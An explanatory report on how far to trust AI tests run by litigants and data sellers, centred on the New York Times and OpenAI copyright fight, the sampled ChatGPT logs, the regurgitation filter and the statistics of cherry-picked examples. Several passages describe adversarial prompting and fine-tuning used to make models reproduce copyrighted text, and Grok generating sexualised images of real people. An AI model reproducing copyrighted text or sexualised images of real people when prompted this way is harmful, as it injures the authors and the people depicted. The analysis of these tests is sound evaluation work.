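# Tests of AI Systems by Parties in Dispute with Their Developers: How Far to Trust Them

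## Who tests AI systems while in dispute with their makers, and why?

Widely used chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok copy articles, misquote sources and invent facts, which affects other businesses. Much of the public evidence about these failures comes from organisations that are suing the chatbots' developers, negotiating licences with them or selling them data. The developers respond with their own tests and figures, and they also have a financial interest in the results.

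A conflicted auditor is a person or organisation that tests an AI system and stands to gain or lose from the result, here mainly through a lawsuit or a licensing deal. The term does not imply dishonesty. A newspaper can publish a true finding that helps its lawsuit, and a developer can publish a true rebuttal. But each has a reason to choose tests and describe results in its own favour.

The biggest of these disputes is in a federal court in Manhattan. In April 2025 a dozen copyright cases against OpenAI, some also naming its investor Microsoft, were brought together there before Judge Sidney Stein. The central question is whether training AI on copyrighted work is "fair use", the US doctrine that permits some copying without a licence. In September 2026 the parties asked Stein to decide it without a trial, and in November he accepted 56 briefs from outsiders, according to *Friends of the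 Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026).

### What a tester is testing

A chatbot runs on a model, a program that has processed enormous amounts of text and generates new text in response to a prompt, the text a user types. Most chatbots pick each next word partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers on different runs.

Developers also revise their models often, so a critic and a developer may be arguing about different systems that share a brand name unless they use a snapshot, a fixed, named version of a model that a tester can query again later. The May 2026 edition of NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026), an audit of 11 chatbots, lists "ChatGPT-5.2" but gives only product names, such as Claude, Gemini and Grok, for the rest.

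Most people use a model through a chatbot app, where the developer adds hidden instructions, filters and often web search. Programmers can use an application programming interface (API), which lets their programs send prompts directly to the model, often with a choice of snapshot. A result from one route does not automatically hold for another. Even two consumer products can differ. In January 2026 the social network X announced that Grok's account there would no longer make images of real people in revealing clothing. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) reported in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that Grok's own app and website continued to produce sexual images in private.

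Regurgitation is output that repeats text from the training data word for word or nearly so. It is easily confused with the effects of retrieval, which is fetching web pages or documents while answering. According to a court brief reported by PPC Land, a marketing trade site, ChatGPT turns the question into a search query and sends it to Microsoft's Bing, which returns links and short snippets. ChatGPT then selects the pages that look relevant, and only then requests their content and writes an answer from it. A tester who finds a newspaper's sentence in an answer therefore has to establish how it got there. If ChatGPT fetched the article while answering, the match is weak evidence about what the model learned in training.

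Output logs are the developer's stored records of what users asked and what the system answered. Outsiders do not normally see them, but a party suing the developer can obtain them through discovery, the stage of a US lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant evidence. On 5 January 2026, Law360 reported, a judge in the Manhattan litigation ruled that OpenAI must give the plaintiffs 20 million anonymised logs.

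### The kinds of stake

Plaintiffs in copyright suits have the most direct interest in testing, because they can use a copied passage as evidence. The New York Times included near-verbatim passages from its articles in its 2023 complaint, and OpenAI suggested that the paper had "cherry-picked" them (Metz, 2024, *OpenAI accuses New York Times of 'not telling the full story'*). Academic researchers can also have ties to plaintiffs. In March 2026, four researchers reported that fine-tuning (extra training on a smaller set of texts) let them extract up to 90 percent of copyrighted books almost verbatim from models including OpenAI's GPT-4o, according to IBTimes UK's *Researchers Challenge OpenAI Defence*. One of the four, Tuhin Chakrabarty, is an expert for authors who are suing OpenAI.

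Other publishers want a licensing deal more than a court victory. Publishers have tended to "sign or sue", as Reuters Institute's *When it comes to AI companies* puts it, and have occasionally done both. The RSL Collective is trying to build a body that could license content on behalf of news organisations worldwide, so that AI developers need not negotiate hundreds of thousands of separate deals. Evidence that chatbots depend on news, or distort it, would strengthen publishers' bargaining position. Media organisations can have a stake in such evidence even when they are not negotiating, because AI assistants compete with them for audiences. For example, in EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 public broadcasters and other public media organisations found a significant issue in almost half of AI assistants' news answers.

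NewsGuard, the company behind the 11-chatbot audit, rates the reliability of news sites and sells data to the firms whose products it tests. It keeps a catalogue of false claims in circulation, which technology companies license, according to NewsGuard's *False Claim Fingerprints Process*. NewsGuard also draws its test prompts from this catalogue. An early release offering the data to AI companies cited NewsGuard's own finding that ChatGPT had produced false or misleading claims on 80 of 100 prompts. NewsGuard has since launched an AI news product that shares revenue with publishers, ABC 17 News reported, so it now competes with the chatbots as well.

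NewsGuard wants AI developers as customers, so it has some reason not to insult them and does not always gain from bad news about their products. It has also put its name to favourable results. Two of its researchers worked with the US broadcaster NPR on 30 questions built from Chinese, Iranian and Russian false narratives, which were the basis of NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026). *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, 2026) reported that the chatbots mostly debunked the falsehoods and did better than search engines.

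Sometimes the developer's side starts the dispute. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, published research critical of X after Elon Musk bought it, and X sued the group in 2023. A federal judge in California dismissed the case. X appealed, and in September 2026 the appeal judges sounded sceptical of its arguments (Law360, *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group*). While the appeal was pending, CCDH tested Grok, which Musk's company xAI makes. It took a random sample of 20,000 images Grok had produced over 11 days and classified 12,995 of them as sexualised (The Decoder, *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*).

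Developers that test their own systems during a dispute are interested parties too. OpenAI told the court that over 96 percent of the instances in which the plaintiffs allege copying by ChatGPT's browsing feature involved only Bing's search snippets, with no request to the publisher's site. That may well be right, but it is one litigant's count. The company's account of the other side's evidence also needs checking. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* states that plaintiffs' lawyers had failed to disclose funding a key study, a paper by Chakrabarty on AI and the book market, that the court granted OpenAI's motion and that the plaintiffs withdrew the study. PayAuthors' *Judge strikes the authors' supplemental expert report* (2026), from a site aimed at authors and their law firms, gives a fuller account. It reports that the plaintiffs gave up the paper on 2 October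 and that Judge Stein granted the motion unopposed four days later, without ruling on who had funded the paper. It also reports that the plaintiffs and the paper's authors had denied the funding allegation under oath.

### Why the interested parties do so much of it

Publishers test AI systems partly because they have the material to do it. To prove that a chatbot copied or misquoted an article, a tester needs the article. Publishers own complete archives, including text behind paywalls, and their staff can tell quickly when a quotation is wrong. The claims against OpenAI and Microsoft now cover 10.8 million articles, a collection that no outside researcher could easily assemble with permission.

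The work also takes money and patience. The New York Times spent $3.8 million on its generative-AI litigation in the third quarter of 2026, against an operating profit of $121.9 million, according to the Japanese trade reporter 久遠 (2026), in *ニューヨーク・タイムズ、デジタル購読者42万人純増で総購読者1376万人に 営業利益16.4%増*. That sum covers the whole litigation, and the share spent on testing is unknown. Still, few university groups have a budget that large, or as strong a reason to spend months comparing chatbot answers with old newspaper stories.

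A lawsuit also gives a plaintiff powers to obtain records that a neutral researcher lacks. The Times first demanded 1.4 billion ChatGPT conversations, by OpenAI's account, and the dispute later narrowed to 20 million. OpenAI (2025) still objected, citing its users' privacy and the federal rule that discovery must be proportionate to the case. It lost, and reports that it has complied. In July 2026, the publishers accused OpenAI of misleading the court for two years about its ability to search its training data and logs for their content, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. The accusation comes from opposing lawyers, but it illustrates how much depends on records that only the developer holds.

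Platforms can also block researchers who aren't in a lawsuit with them. Marsh writes in *Sexualized images on X* that X blocked research by AlgorithmWatch, a group that studies automated systems, into sexualised images on the platform. X's case against CCDH concerned automated collection of posts, which many outsiders rely on to study a platform. A small research group could reasonably see the case as a warning, even though X has so far lost.

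Tests by parties in dispute with developers are likely to give a skewed picture of which failures matter. Copying from newspapers and books harms wealthy parties who can document it. A failure that harms scattered individuals who can't afford experts will probably get less testing, however common it is.

### Three questions to put to a reported failure

People on both sides of these disputes slip between three questions, often within a sentence: whether an AI system can behave in the disputed way, how often it does, and whether it does so with ordinary users.

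The answer to "can it happen?" is an existence claim, meaning a claim that a system can fail in a given way at least once. Answering "how often?" requires a rate claim, which covers a stated set of uses. The set matters because the failure rate on prompts a tester wrote may differ widely from the rate on prompts the public types.

In an invented case, a lawyer for the Saltmarsh Gazette pastes the first three paragraphs of an old article into a chatbot, with web search switched off, and asks for the rest. The chatbot returns the next 200 words exactly as the Gazette printed them. Coincidence cannot plausibly explain a match of that length, so the test shows that the chatbot can reproduce the article's text, however many later attempts fail to.

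The lawyer's screenshot is much less useful for anything else. It would look the same whether the chatbot copied the article on the first attempt or copies it only once in 1,000 runs and the lawyer kept trying. At that rate, 3,000 attempts would give about a 95 percent chance of at least one copy.

The lawyer's test also doesn't show whether readers ever see such copies, since few people paste in the opening of an article that they evidently already have. Suppose the developer searches its logs and finds prompts of this kind in one of every 100,000 conversations, and repeated tests show that 40 percent of them produce copied text. Then four conversations in a million contain a copied article, which is 400 a day on a service with 100 million daily conversations. The developer's rate of 0.0004 percent and the Gazette's count of 400 copies a day would both be accurate, but neither could be calculated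 from the lawyer's test.

The same distinction applies to the real tests. The fine-tuning study supports an existence claim. Ordinary users do not retrain a model before asking it a question, so the 90 percent figure does not show what they see, though it may be enough for an argument about what the model has stored.

NewsGuard's audits report how often chatbots repeat false claims, and that rate depends heavily on the choice of prompts. According to NewsGuard's *AI False Claims Monitor*, its analysts put each of ten false claims to a chatbot in three styles, for a total of 30 prompts: an innocent question, a leading question that assumes the claim is true, and a prompt from someone trying to generate misinformation. The January 2026 edition of NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reported that the 11 chatbots repeated false claims more than 28 percent of the time. For a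 typical chatbot that is eight or nine answers out of 30, all of which could in principle come from the ten malicious prompts. Readers interested in ordinary use need the rate for innocent questions alone.

A NewsGuard audit of election answers in September 2026 has a similar limit. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) reports that 48.2 percent of 168 answers cited partisan sites that resemble local newspapers. But NewsGuard had built the prompts around 12 such sites, so the percentage does not apply to voters' questions in general.

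CCDH came closer to ordinary use because it sampled images Grok had already made for the public rather than writing its own prompts. Its estimate that 65 percent of the images were sexualised depends on its definition, which included people in swimwear. Conger and colleagues reported a separate New York Times analysis that counted only images of women and put the share at 41 percent or more. Both figures describe images posted on X, not those people generated privately in Grok's app.

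Whether a failure reaches ordinary users may matter in law. Sag (2026), in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag*, supports OpenAI's fair-use defence and argues that courts should look at outputs "under realistic conditions". OpenAI makes a related factual claim when it complains that the Times forced regurgitation in a way that "is not how people use ChatGPT". The evidence for that claim is in the output logs, and for most of the dispute only OpenAI could have counted how often regurgitation appears in them. The plaintiffs now have access to 20 million conversations, so they too should be expected to provide a count.

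## What did The New York Times and OpenAI each show about copied articles?

Experts for both sides have now searched those 20 million conversations for copied articles, and OpenAI says all of them found very few. The lawsuit began with different evidence, 100 examples in which the Times had deliberately got a model to continue its articles.

### Exhibit J and the "hacking" charge

The Times sued on 27 December 2023 and attached the examples to its complaint as Exhibit J. They came from GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model. The testers prompted GPT-4 with the first part of each article and let it write the rest. The exhibit sets the model's continuation beside the original text, with matching words in red. In many examples, the matching text runs for several paragraphs with only an occasional word changed.

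The complaint also included more everyday ChatGPT conversations. In one, the user said the paywall had locked them out of "Snow Fall", the paper's 2012 feature about an avalanche, and asked for the first paragraph.

In a brief against book authors who are suing it in the same court, OpenAI (2026) accepts that a model may memorise a passage that appears hundreds of times in its training data, for instance because many websites quoted it. If someone then supplies the opening, usually with customised settings, the model may produce the next few sentences verbatim. The company calls this highly atypical.

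In February 2024 OpenAI asked the court to dismiss parts of the suit and criticized the Times's testing. It wrote that the Times had "paid someone to hack OpenAI's products". According to OpenAI, the testers needed tens of thousands of attempts, exploited a bug that OpenAI was committed to fixing, and used deceptive prompts that broke its terms of use. OpenAI also said that they had fed the model parts of the articles they wanted it to reproduce, and that nearly all of those articles were available on other public websites.

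The Times's lawyer Ian Crosby answered that the supposed hacking was simply a search for evidence of copying, and that the copying went well beyond the examples in the complaint. In a filing the next month, the paper said it had prompted GPT-4 with the first few words or sentences of its articles.

The Times has the stronger argument about hacking. Exhibit J includes the prompts, and typing the start of an article into a product that OpenAI sells is not hacking, even if the terms of use forbid it. The objection about the number of attempts is more serious, but OpenAI had a way to count them. According to News Plaintiffs (2026), a motion by the Times and the other publishers suing OpenAI, the company searched its API logs for the Exhibit J examples shortly after the complaint arrived. The Times did not publish its failed attempts, and the parties later disputed whether it had to hand them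 over.

If OpenAI's count is right, the testers' success rate was low but not negligible. A hundred successes would be one in 200 if they made 20,000 attempts, or one in 900 if they made 90,000. These are minimum rates, because the Times said it had more examples than it filed.

### How the sample came about

In early 2024, neither side gave a rate of copying in ordinary use. Measuring it required searching the output logs, and OpenAI compresses old logs before putting them into long-term storage. OpenAI (2025) told the court that to find every conversation mentioning The New York Times, for example, it would have to decompress and process billions of conversations. The two sides therefore agreed to use a sample.

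The publishers first proposed 1.4 billion conversations, then asked the court for 120 million, from December 2022 to November 2024. They eventually accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million. In August 2025, the publishers gave OpenAI a list of nearly 20 million conversations that they had chosen using metadata (information such as a conversation's date). OpenAI therefore can't have hand-picked the original sample to make itself look good.

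The publishers' own expert expected relevant material to be rare, estimating that it would probably appear in 0.001 to 0.006 percent of conversations, or 200 to 1,200 in 20 million. OpenAI (2025) treated the estimate as a concession that almost all the logs were irrelevant, and complained that the publishers were backing away from it. A conversation can be relevant without containing word-for-word copying, so the estimate does not predict the number of verbatim matches.

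OpenAI proposed to find the relevant conversations using search terms and matching runs of words, and to hand over only those. The publishers wanted the whole sample. News Plaintiffs (2025), a letter to the court, dismissed the company's concern for its users' privacy as "simply a pretext". The publishers won before Magistrate Judge Ona Wang, who manages discovery in the case, and then before Judge Stein. The ruling made the eventual rate more credible, because nobody can check a rate properly from a set of conversations that one party has already filtered.

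OpenAI delivered the sample on 15 December 2025 with more than 19 billion redactions, made with an AI tool. At a hearing a month later, Wang calculated that this came to over a thousand redactions per log and called the data "unusable". OpenAI supplied a version with fewer redactions on 22 January, a week before the main stage of discovery closed. The publishers say that the remaining redactions, some of which cover their own names and web domains, still hampered their searches. That's plausible, since a missing name in the middle of a sentence can prevent an exact match.

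Part of the sample also differs from the publishers' list. The publishers say OpenAI replaced over a million conversations because it had deleted the originals, and another 731,402 because of a processing error. They put the total at two million, or 10 percent of the sample. That total is right only if "over a million" means nearly 1.3 million, so the true share could be closer to 9 percent. The publishers argue that the replacements left too few conversations in which ChatGPT had used retrieval, and the sample is their main source of evidence about that feature.

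### Project Giraffe and the filter

While the parties were negotiating over the sample, OpenAI already had other collections of conversations, assembled as part of Project Giraffe, an internal effort to study and prevent regurgitation. Most public information about the project comes from the publishers' account of testimony that Vincent Monaco, an OpenAI employee, gave on the company's behalf. The public version of that account is heavily redacted.

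The publishers say the work began in May 2022, six months before ChatGPT's launch. They report that OpenAI built tools to search its training data for their articles, strip personal details from conversations and run tests on the results. By June 2023, OpenAI had a set of 78 million conversations without personal details, and it also compiled a set of 10 million. The redactions hide what the tests found.

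The publishers say a filter for copied text came from this project. OpenAI describes its filter as a fail-safe behind three other measures: removing duplicate passages from the training data, adjusting the training process to discourage memorisation, and training the finished model to refuse requests for copyrighted text.

The filter is a Bloom filter, a compact way to check whether an item belongs to a very large set. It starts as a long row of zeros. Several formulas convert each passage on the block list into positions in the row, and the zeros at those positions become ones. To check new output, the system applies the same formulas and looks at the resulting positions. If any position holds a zero, the text is certainly not on the list, and if all hold ones, it probably is.

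OpenAI could not feasibly check every answer against the hundreds of billions of words in its training data, so it ran tests to find the passages its models were most prone to repeat and put those on the filter's list. The filter can stop the listed passages, but not any that the tests missed. It will probably miss reworded versions too.

Logs from after the filter was introduced record how the finished product behaves, which is what matters to users. They don't show how much copied text the model would have produced without the filter, so the publishers needed older logs to measure that. On 9 March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over 88 million of these older logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). The number matches the two Giraffe sets combined.

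OpenAI had resisted, calling such data "non-representative". In May it told the publishers that the larger set had been available to them since April 2025, on a machine for inspecting training data. The publishers answered that OpenAI had either disclosed the set without realising it or buried it. These older conversations involve no retrieval, so they are evidence only of what the models learned in training.

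### The sanctions motion

On 9 July 2026 the publishers asked the court to penalise OpenAI for its conduct in discovery. They want the judge to bar the company from relying on the 20 million conversations for any purpose, and to accept as fact that ChatGPT's logs contain, or would have contained, "substantial and systematic" regurgitation of their work. If the judge agreed, OpenAI could not dispute that finding, and the jury would hear of it. The publishers also want OpenAI to pay their costs. Steven Lieberman, who represents the Daily News and seven sister papers, accused OpenAI of "hiding and destroying evidence", according to ABC News' *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (2026).

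The publishers still want to use the sample themselves to show how the products work. A skewed sample can support a claim that something happens even if it can't support a claim about how often, so their position is less one-sided than it sounds.

Some of the publishers' case rests on what Wang has already found or said. She found that OpenAI's objections had "impeded, delayed and frustrated" the questioning of Monaco at his first deposition (sworn testimony outside the courtroom), and she ordered a second. OpenAI had also stripped personal details from all 20 million logs and then refused to produce them. In December 2025 Wang wrote that the company had either changed its mind or never meant to hand them over, and that neither explanation boded well for it. She made her "unusable" remark about the redactions from the bench.

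The most serious charges are still allegations. The publishers say OpenAI violated an order of 13 May 2025 to keep all logs that it would otherwise delete. In February 2026 Wang called the company's compliance with that order an "ongoing issue", which is not a finding that OpenAI violated it.

The News Plaintiffs accuse OpenAI of misleading the court about its ability to search its data. In September 2024, OpenAI's lawyers said it lacked tools to search its training data efficiently. In May 2025, Monaco declared that OpenAI's systems had no mechanism for searching a large set of logs for specific content. The News Plaintiffs say Monaco's April 2026 testimony contradicted these statements, but the decisive passages are redacted.

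OpenAI's lawyers had offered a partial defence before the motion, telling Wang that Giraffe was meant to answer "a different question" from the publishers', though a closely related one. Being able to search 88 million conversations already in readable form also doesn't mean that OpenAI could search billions of compressed ones, so its statements about its whole archive may have been accurate. Monaco's declaration is harder to defend, because it also covered logs that OpenAI had already decompressed.

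Wang had put off an earlier request for sanctions in March, and the July motion was still pending on 4 September, when both sides asked Stein for judgment without a trial. Because that motion was pending, the publishers sought judgment on ChatGPT-style outputs only against Microsoft, PPC Land reported. In March the parties had asked to finish their written arguments on 6 November. That made a ruling in 2026 less likely, according to *Parties ask for 3 week extension in OpenAI MDL litigation* (2026), from ChatGPT Is Eating the World, a site that follows AI copyright cases.

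### Twenty-four matches

In its *Defendants' Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), filed on 4 September, OpenAI reported that its expert had searched the 20 million conversations for the publishers' articles and found 24 instances of verbatim regurgitation. OpenAI repeated the figure in a brief of 23 October, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026).

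The count depends on what qualifies as a match. OpenAI calls the 24 instances "verbatim" but gives no minimum length alongside the number. In the parallel search for books, its expert counted "verbatim or near-verbatim" passages in the same logs and found 14, the longest 122 words. If the news search counted only long exact matches, it could have missed a copy with a word changed in every line. If it counted very short ones, some of the 24 may be trivial.

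The publishers set out an explicit rule for matching their articles to the copies in OpenAI's training data. For the Times and the Daily News papers, 80 percent of an article's three-word sequences must appear in the copy, and the two texts must share a run of 16 words, PPC Land reported. A similar public rule for outputs would help outsiders judge whether 24 is low because copying is rare or because the test was strict.

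OpenAI reasonably divided by the number of conversations. The 20 million conversations contain about 95 million separate answers, so it could have reported a rate about a fifth as high by dividing by answers instead.

The publishers' experts searched user conversations themselves, and OpenAI presents their rates as confirmation of its own. The rate for the Times and the Daily News papers was 0.00011 percent, or about 22 matches in 20 million, close to OpenAI's 24. The other publishers' experts found far lower rates: 0.00002 percent for Ziff Davis, which owns CNET and PCMag, 0.000002 percent for The Intercept, and 0.000008 percent for the Center for Investigative Reporting.

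The lower rates are weaker confirmation than they look. They appear to cover each publisher's own articles. The Intercept's rate also cannot come from the sample of 20 million logs alone, because even one match in 20 million would be 0.000005 percent, more than twice that rate. Two matches in 108 million logs would fit, and that is the combined size of the sample and the 88 million older logs.

According to PPC Land, the two sides' opening expert reports listed 68 alleged regurgitations across 108 million conversations, or 0.6 per million. OpenAI's expert concluded that a user would have recognised the source in 63 of them. If the 108 million include the older logs, conversations from before the filter seem to contain no more copying than the rest, which supports OpenAI's claim that regurgitation was already rare. This evidence is only suggestive, because OpenAI itself objected that such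 data were unrepresentative, and the experts may have counted differently.

The matches were also short. The longest that OpenAI reports for news articles were 29 and 43 words, evidently from two different searches, whereas many of the copies in Exhibit J ran for paragraphs.

### From a rate to a total

Twenty-four in 20 million is 1.2 per million. A count this small could have been noticeably different by chance alone. Statisticians usually model rare, independent events with the Poisson distribution. If a sample of this size would contain λ copies on average, the probability of finding exactly k is λ^k × e^(−λ) / k!.

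A 95 percent interval contains the values of λ that fit reasonably well with a count of 24, which here run from 15.4 to 35.7. If λ were 15.4, a count of 24 or more would occur only 2.5 percent of the time, and if λ were 35.7, a count of 24 or fewer would be equally unlikely. Dividing both limits by 20 million conversations gives a range of about 0.8 to 1.8 copies per million.

This interval accounts only for random sampling error. It is reliable only if the expert found every copy and the sampled conversations resemble the others. The replaced logs are relevant to the second condition.

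Suppose that OpenAI replaced 2 million of the 20 million conversations, and that the originals contained copies at 10 times the usual rate of 1.2 per million. The originals would have contained 24 copies and the other 18 million conversations would contain 21.6, for a total of 45.6, or about 2.3 per million. If the originals had 100 times the usual rate, they would have contained 240 copies, and the overall rate would be about 13 per million.

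Nobody has publicly shown that the missing conversations differed from the others. People may be quicker to delete chats in which they got around a paywall, but a 100-fold difference would be remarkable. Even if copied passages were 100 times as common in the missing conversations, only about one in 76,000 would contain one. The deletions may turn out to be serious misconduct, but copying was probably rare in the deleted conversations too.

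Even a rare event can happen many times across enough logs. News Plaintiffs say that OpenAI has compressed "tens of billions" of consumer ChatGPT logs since the Times sued. The table uses 20 billion, a cautious reading of that phrase.

| Assumption | Copies per million conversations | Copies in 20 billion conversations |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's count | 1.2 | 24,000 |
| 95 percent interval around it | 0.8 to 1.8 | 15,000 to 36,000 |
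| Missing logs had 10 times the rate | 2.3 | 46,000 |
| Missing logs had 100 times the rate | 13 | 262,000 |

OpenAI's own description of its traffic, "hundreds of millions" of ChatGPT conversations each month, gives a smaller total. At 500 million conversations a month, OpenAI's rate implies 600 copied passages a month, or 7,200 a year. If the reported lengths are typical, nearly all of these would be a sentence or two rather than an article.

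All these totals exclude copies of other newspapers' articles, because the expert searched only for articles from the publishers who sued. They also exclude business accounts and programs that use the API, because the sample contains only consumer ChatGPT conversations. The publishers allege that OpenAI destroyed virtually all its API logs. If so, nobody can now calculate the rate of copying through the API, which OpenAI searched for the Exhibit J examples.

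### Tests that tried to force copying

Both sides also prompted the models directly, as the Times had done for Exhibit J, but with far more prompts. OpenAI describes two tests by its expert. In the first, he submitted prompts about 710 randomly chosen articles and found no regurgitation in more than 68,000 outputs.

That result is stronger than it would be if he had chosen the articles himself, but it doesn't rule out a good deal of copying. If prompts like his could extract text from 0.4 percent of the 10.8 million articles at stake, which is more than 40,000 articles, a random sample of 710 would still include none of them about one time in 17.

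For the second test, OpenAI's expert picked 19 articles at random, one from each outlet, and used more than 9,400 "adversarial" prompts, designed to make the model copy. On average, the models reproduced 2.3 percent of the text. OpenAI stresses how little that is, but the test also supports the Times's original point, since OpenAI's own expert got its models to reproduce text from news articles.

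Experts for the Times, the Daily News papers and Ziff Davis used over 250 million prompts, some of them on models and settings unavailable to ordinary ChatGPT users. OpenAI says they extracted some text from fewer than 2.6 percent of the articles, and on average less than 4.4 percent of the text of those articles. In a very large archive, even a low percentage can be many articles. For example, 2.5 percent of 10 million articles would be 250,000.

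Multiplying 2.6 percent by 4.4 percent gives about 0.1 percent of the publishers' text. Oddly, OpenAI's expert got 2.3 percent, some 20 times as much, from articles he picked at random. One possible reason is that he used about 500 prompts per article, while 250 million prompts spread over 10 million articles would be only 25 each. He may also have counted shorter matches, or happened to pick 19 articles that the models reproduce more than most. Both percentages depend partly on the test, since more prompting will tend to raise them and a stricter definition of a match will lower them.

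Percentages can also mislead when a work is long, because a small share of it can still be a lot of text. In the authors' case, the plaintiffs' expert used more than 5.3 million prompts, and the longest continuous passage he extracted was 1,899 words of *A Game of Thrones*. OpenAI points out that this is only 0.62 percent of the book, but it is longer than most newspaper articles.

### Why both sides can be right

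The Times's examples and OpenAI's count show different things. For Exhibit J, testers gave GPT-4 the opening of an article and asked only for the continuation, evidently through the API, since OpenAI looked for the examples there. The 20 million conversations come from people using consumer ChatGPT for any purpose. OpenAI had also trained its models to refuse requests for copyrighted text, and at some point it added the filter.

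The arithmetic of the Saltmarsh Gazette example reconciles the two rates. Prompts like those in Exhibit J might work once in 500 attempts, which is within the range implied by OpenAI's own count. If one ordinary conversation in 1,000 contained such a prompt (an invented figure), these prompts would produce two copied passages per million conversations, close to the 1.2 that OpenAI found.

Each side nonetheless claims more than its evidence supports. OpenAI still accuses the Times of manipulating prompts to "manufacture" regurgitation. Prompts can draw out memorised text, but they can't explain how GPT-4 produced paragraphs of an article that the prompt did not contain. The publishers want the court to accept "substantial and systematic" regurgitation as a fact, although OpenAI says the publishers' own experts found about one case per million conversations. They ask for this as a penalty for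 lost evidence, and a judge may decide that OpenAI deserves it, but the penalty would not be an estimate of how often ChatGPT copies.

The regurgitation rate also doesn't measure whether ChatGPT harms newspapers, because a chatbot could take a newspaper's readers by retelling the news entirely in its own words, which a search for verbatim matches would miss. The Times mainly argued in September that OpenAI and Microsoft had copied its work at scale to build commercial substitutes, according to Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* (2026).

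## What can be inferred from examples that one side picked?

The Times put only its successful attempts in Exhibit J. Anyone could check that GPT-4's text matched the articles, but not how many attempts the testers had needed. If that number was high, the examples are much weaker evidence that the model copies often.

### How the number of attempts changes the evidence

Let p be the probability that a single attempt produces a failure, and n the number of attempts. If the attempts are independent, the probability that none produces a failure is (1 − p)^n, so the probability of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

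Suppose the true failure rate is either 1 percent or 0.01 percent, and a tester shows one failure without saying whether there were others. With 100 attempts, the chance of at least one failure is 63.4 percent at the higher rate and 1.0 percent at the lower. The ratio of these chances, called the likelihood ratio, measures how strongly the evidence favours one rate over the other. Here it is about 64 to 1 in favour of the higher rate. With 30,000 attempts, it is only 1.05 to 1.

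| Attempts | Chance of a failure if the rate is 1 percent | Chance of a failure if the rate is 0.01 percent | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 percent | 0.01 percent | 100 |
| 100 | 63.4 percent | 1.0 percent | 64 |
| 1,000 | over 99.9 percent | 9.5 percent | 10.5 |
| 10,000 | over 99.9 percent | 63.2 percent | 1.6 |
| 30,000 | over 99.9 percent | 95.0 percent | 1.05 |

Someone who at first thought the two rates equally likely would be 98 percent sure of the higher one after seeing a failure from 100 attempts, but only 51 percent sure if it came from 30,000.

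Readers usually don't know how many attempts the tester made, and even a slight suspicion that the number was large greatly weakens the evidence. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 90 percent chance that the tester made 100 attempts and a 10 percent chance that the tester made 30,000. The likelihood ratio is then about 6, compared with 64 if the reader were certain of 100 attempts. If the reader finds the two numbers equally likely, the ratio is 1.7. A tester who can keep trying indefinitely will eventually find a failure at any rate above zero, so the example shows only that the rate is not zero.

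The number of failures matters too. A tester who reports exactly one failure in 30,000 attempts has practically ruled out a failure rate of 1 percent, which would have produced about 300 failures.

One genuine failure proves that a system can fail, no matter how many attempts it took to find. But if a grader wrongly marks one good answer in 10,000 as a failure, 30,000 attempts on a flawless system have a 95 percent chance of producing at least one false alarm. *A Simple Way to Deal with Cherry-picking* (2018) applies the same formula to claims that a new algorithm is better than an old one. With the usual 5 percent threshold for statistical significance, someone who can choose among 20 datasets has a 64 percent chance of finding an improvement that isn't real. Somebody therefore has to check the published example itself, which is easier for several copied paragraphs than for an answer that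 the tester judged misleading.

A developer can use the formula in the other direction, by making too few attempts for a copy to be likely. In *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024) gave Pythia 12B, an openly available model, the first 50 tokens (words or parts of words) of a passage from its training data. When the model always chose the most probable next token, it departed from the original partway through. When it chose partly at random, as most chatbots do, it produced an exact copy of the next 50 tokens 16.2 percent of the time. At that rate, 17 attempts give a 95 percent chance of at least one copy.

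Eight of the nine authors worked at Google or Google DeepMind, yet they warn that one-attempt tests, including those in Google's own Gemini reports, may understate the copying that users see. The warning is more credible because it doesn't flatter their employer. They also describe how to calculate p without repeated attempts, by multiplying the probabilities that the model assigns to each successive token. The developer of a closed model can always see these probabilities, but outsiders often can't.

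### Ten accurate rates from one chatbot

Even a tester who discloses every attempt can still change the result considerably. Suppose the Saltmarsh Gazette sends 1,000 prompts to the current version of a chatbot. Half contain the opening of an article and ask for the rest, and half are ordinary questions about the news. The chatbot refuses 400 of the requests to continue an article and copies at least 50 consecutive words in response to 20 others. It copies nothing in its answers to the ordinary questions. The overall rate of copying is 20 in 1,000, or 2 percent.

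Each row of the table changes one choice and leaves the others as they were.

| Choice | An option that suits the Gazette | An option that suits the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Which prompts | Only article openings: 20 of 500, or 4 percent | Only ordinary questions: 0 of 500 |
| Which model | Last year's version: 50 of 1,000, or 5 percent | A version with a new filter: 2 of 1,000, or 0.2 percent |
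| When to stop | After 100 prompts and 5 copies: 5 percent | After 40 prompts, before the first copy: 0 percent |
| How to grade | Count any 10 matching words: 60 of 1,000, or 6 percent | Count only complete articles: 1 of 1,000, or 0.1 percent |
| Which runs to count | Leave out refusals: 20 of 600, or 3.3 percent | Leave out 15 copies blamed on a bug: 5 of 985, or 0.5 percent |

Choices can have a larger effect in combination. If the Gazette uses only article openings and leaves out the refusals, it can report 20 copies in 100 answers, ten times the original rate. None of this requires a false statement, and some of the choices are reasonable. For example, last year's version is the right one to test if the lawsuit concerns last year. The choices become a problem when testers make them after seeing which option helps their side.

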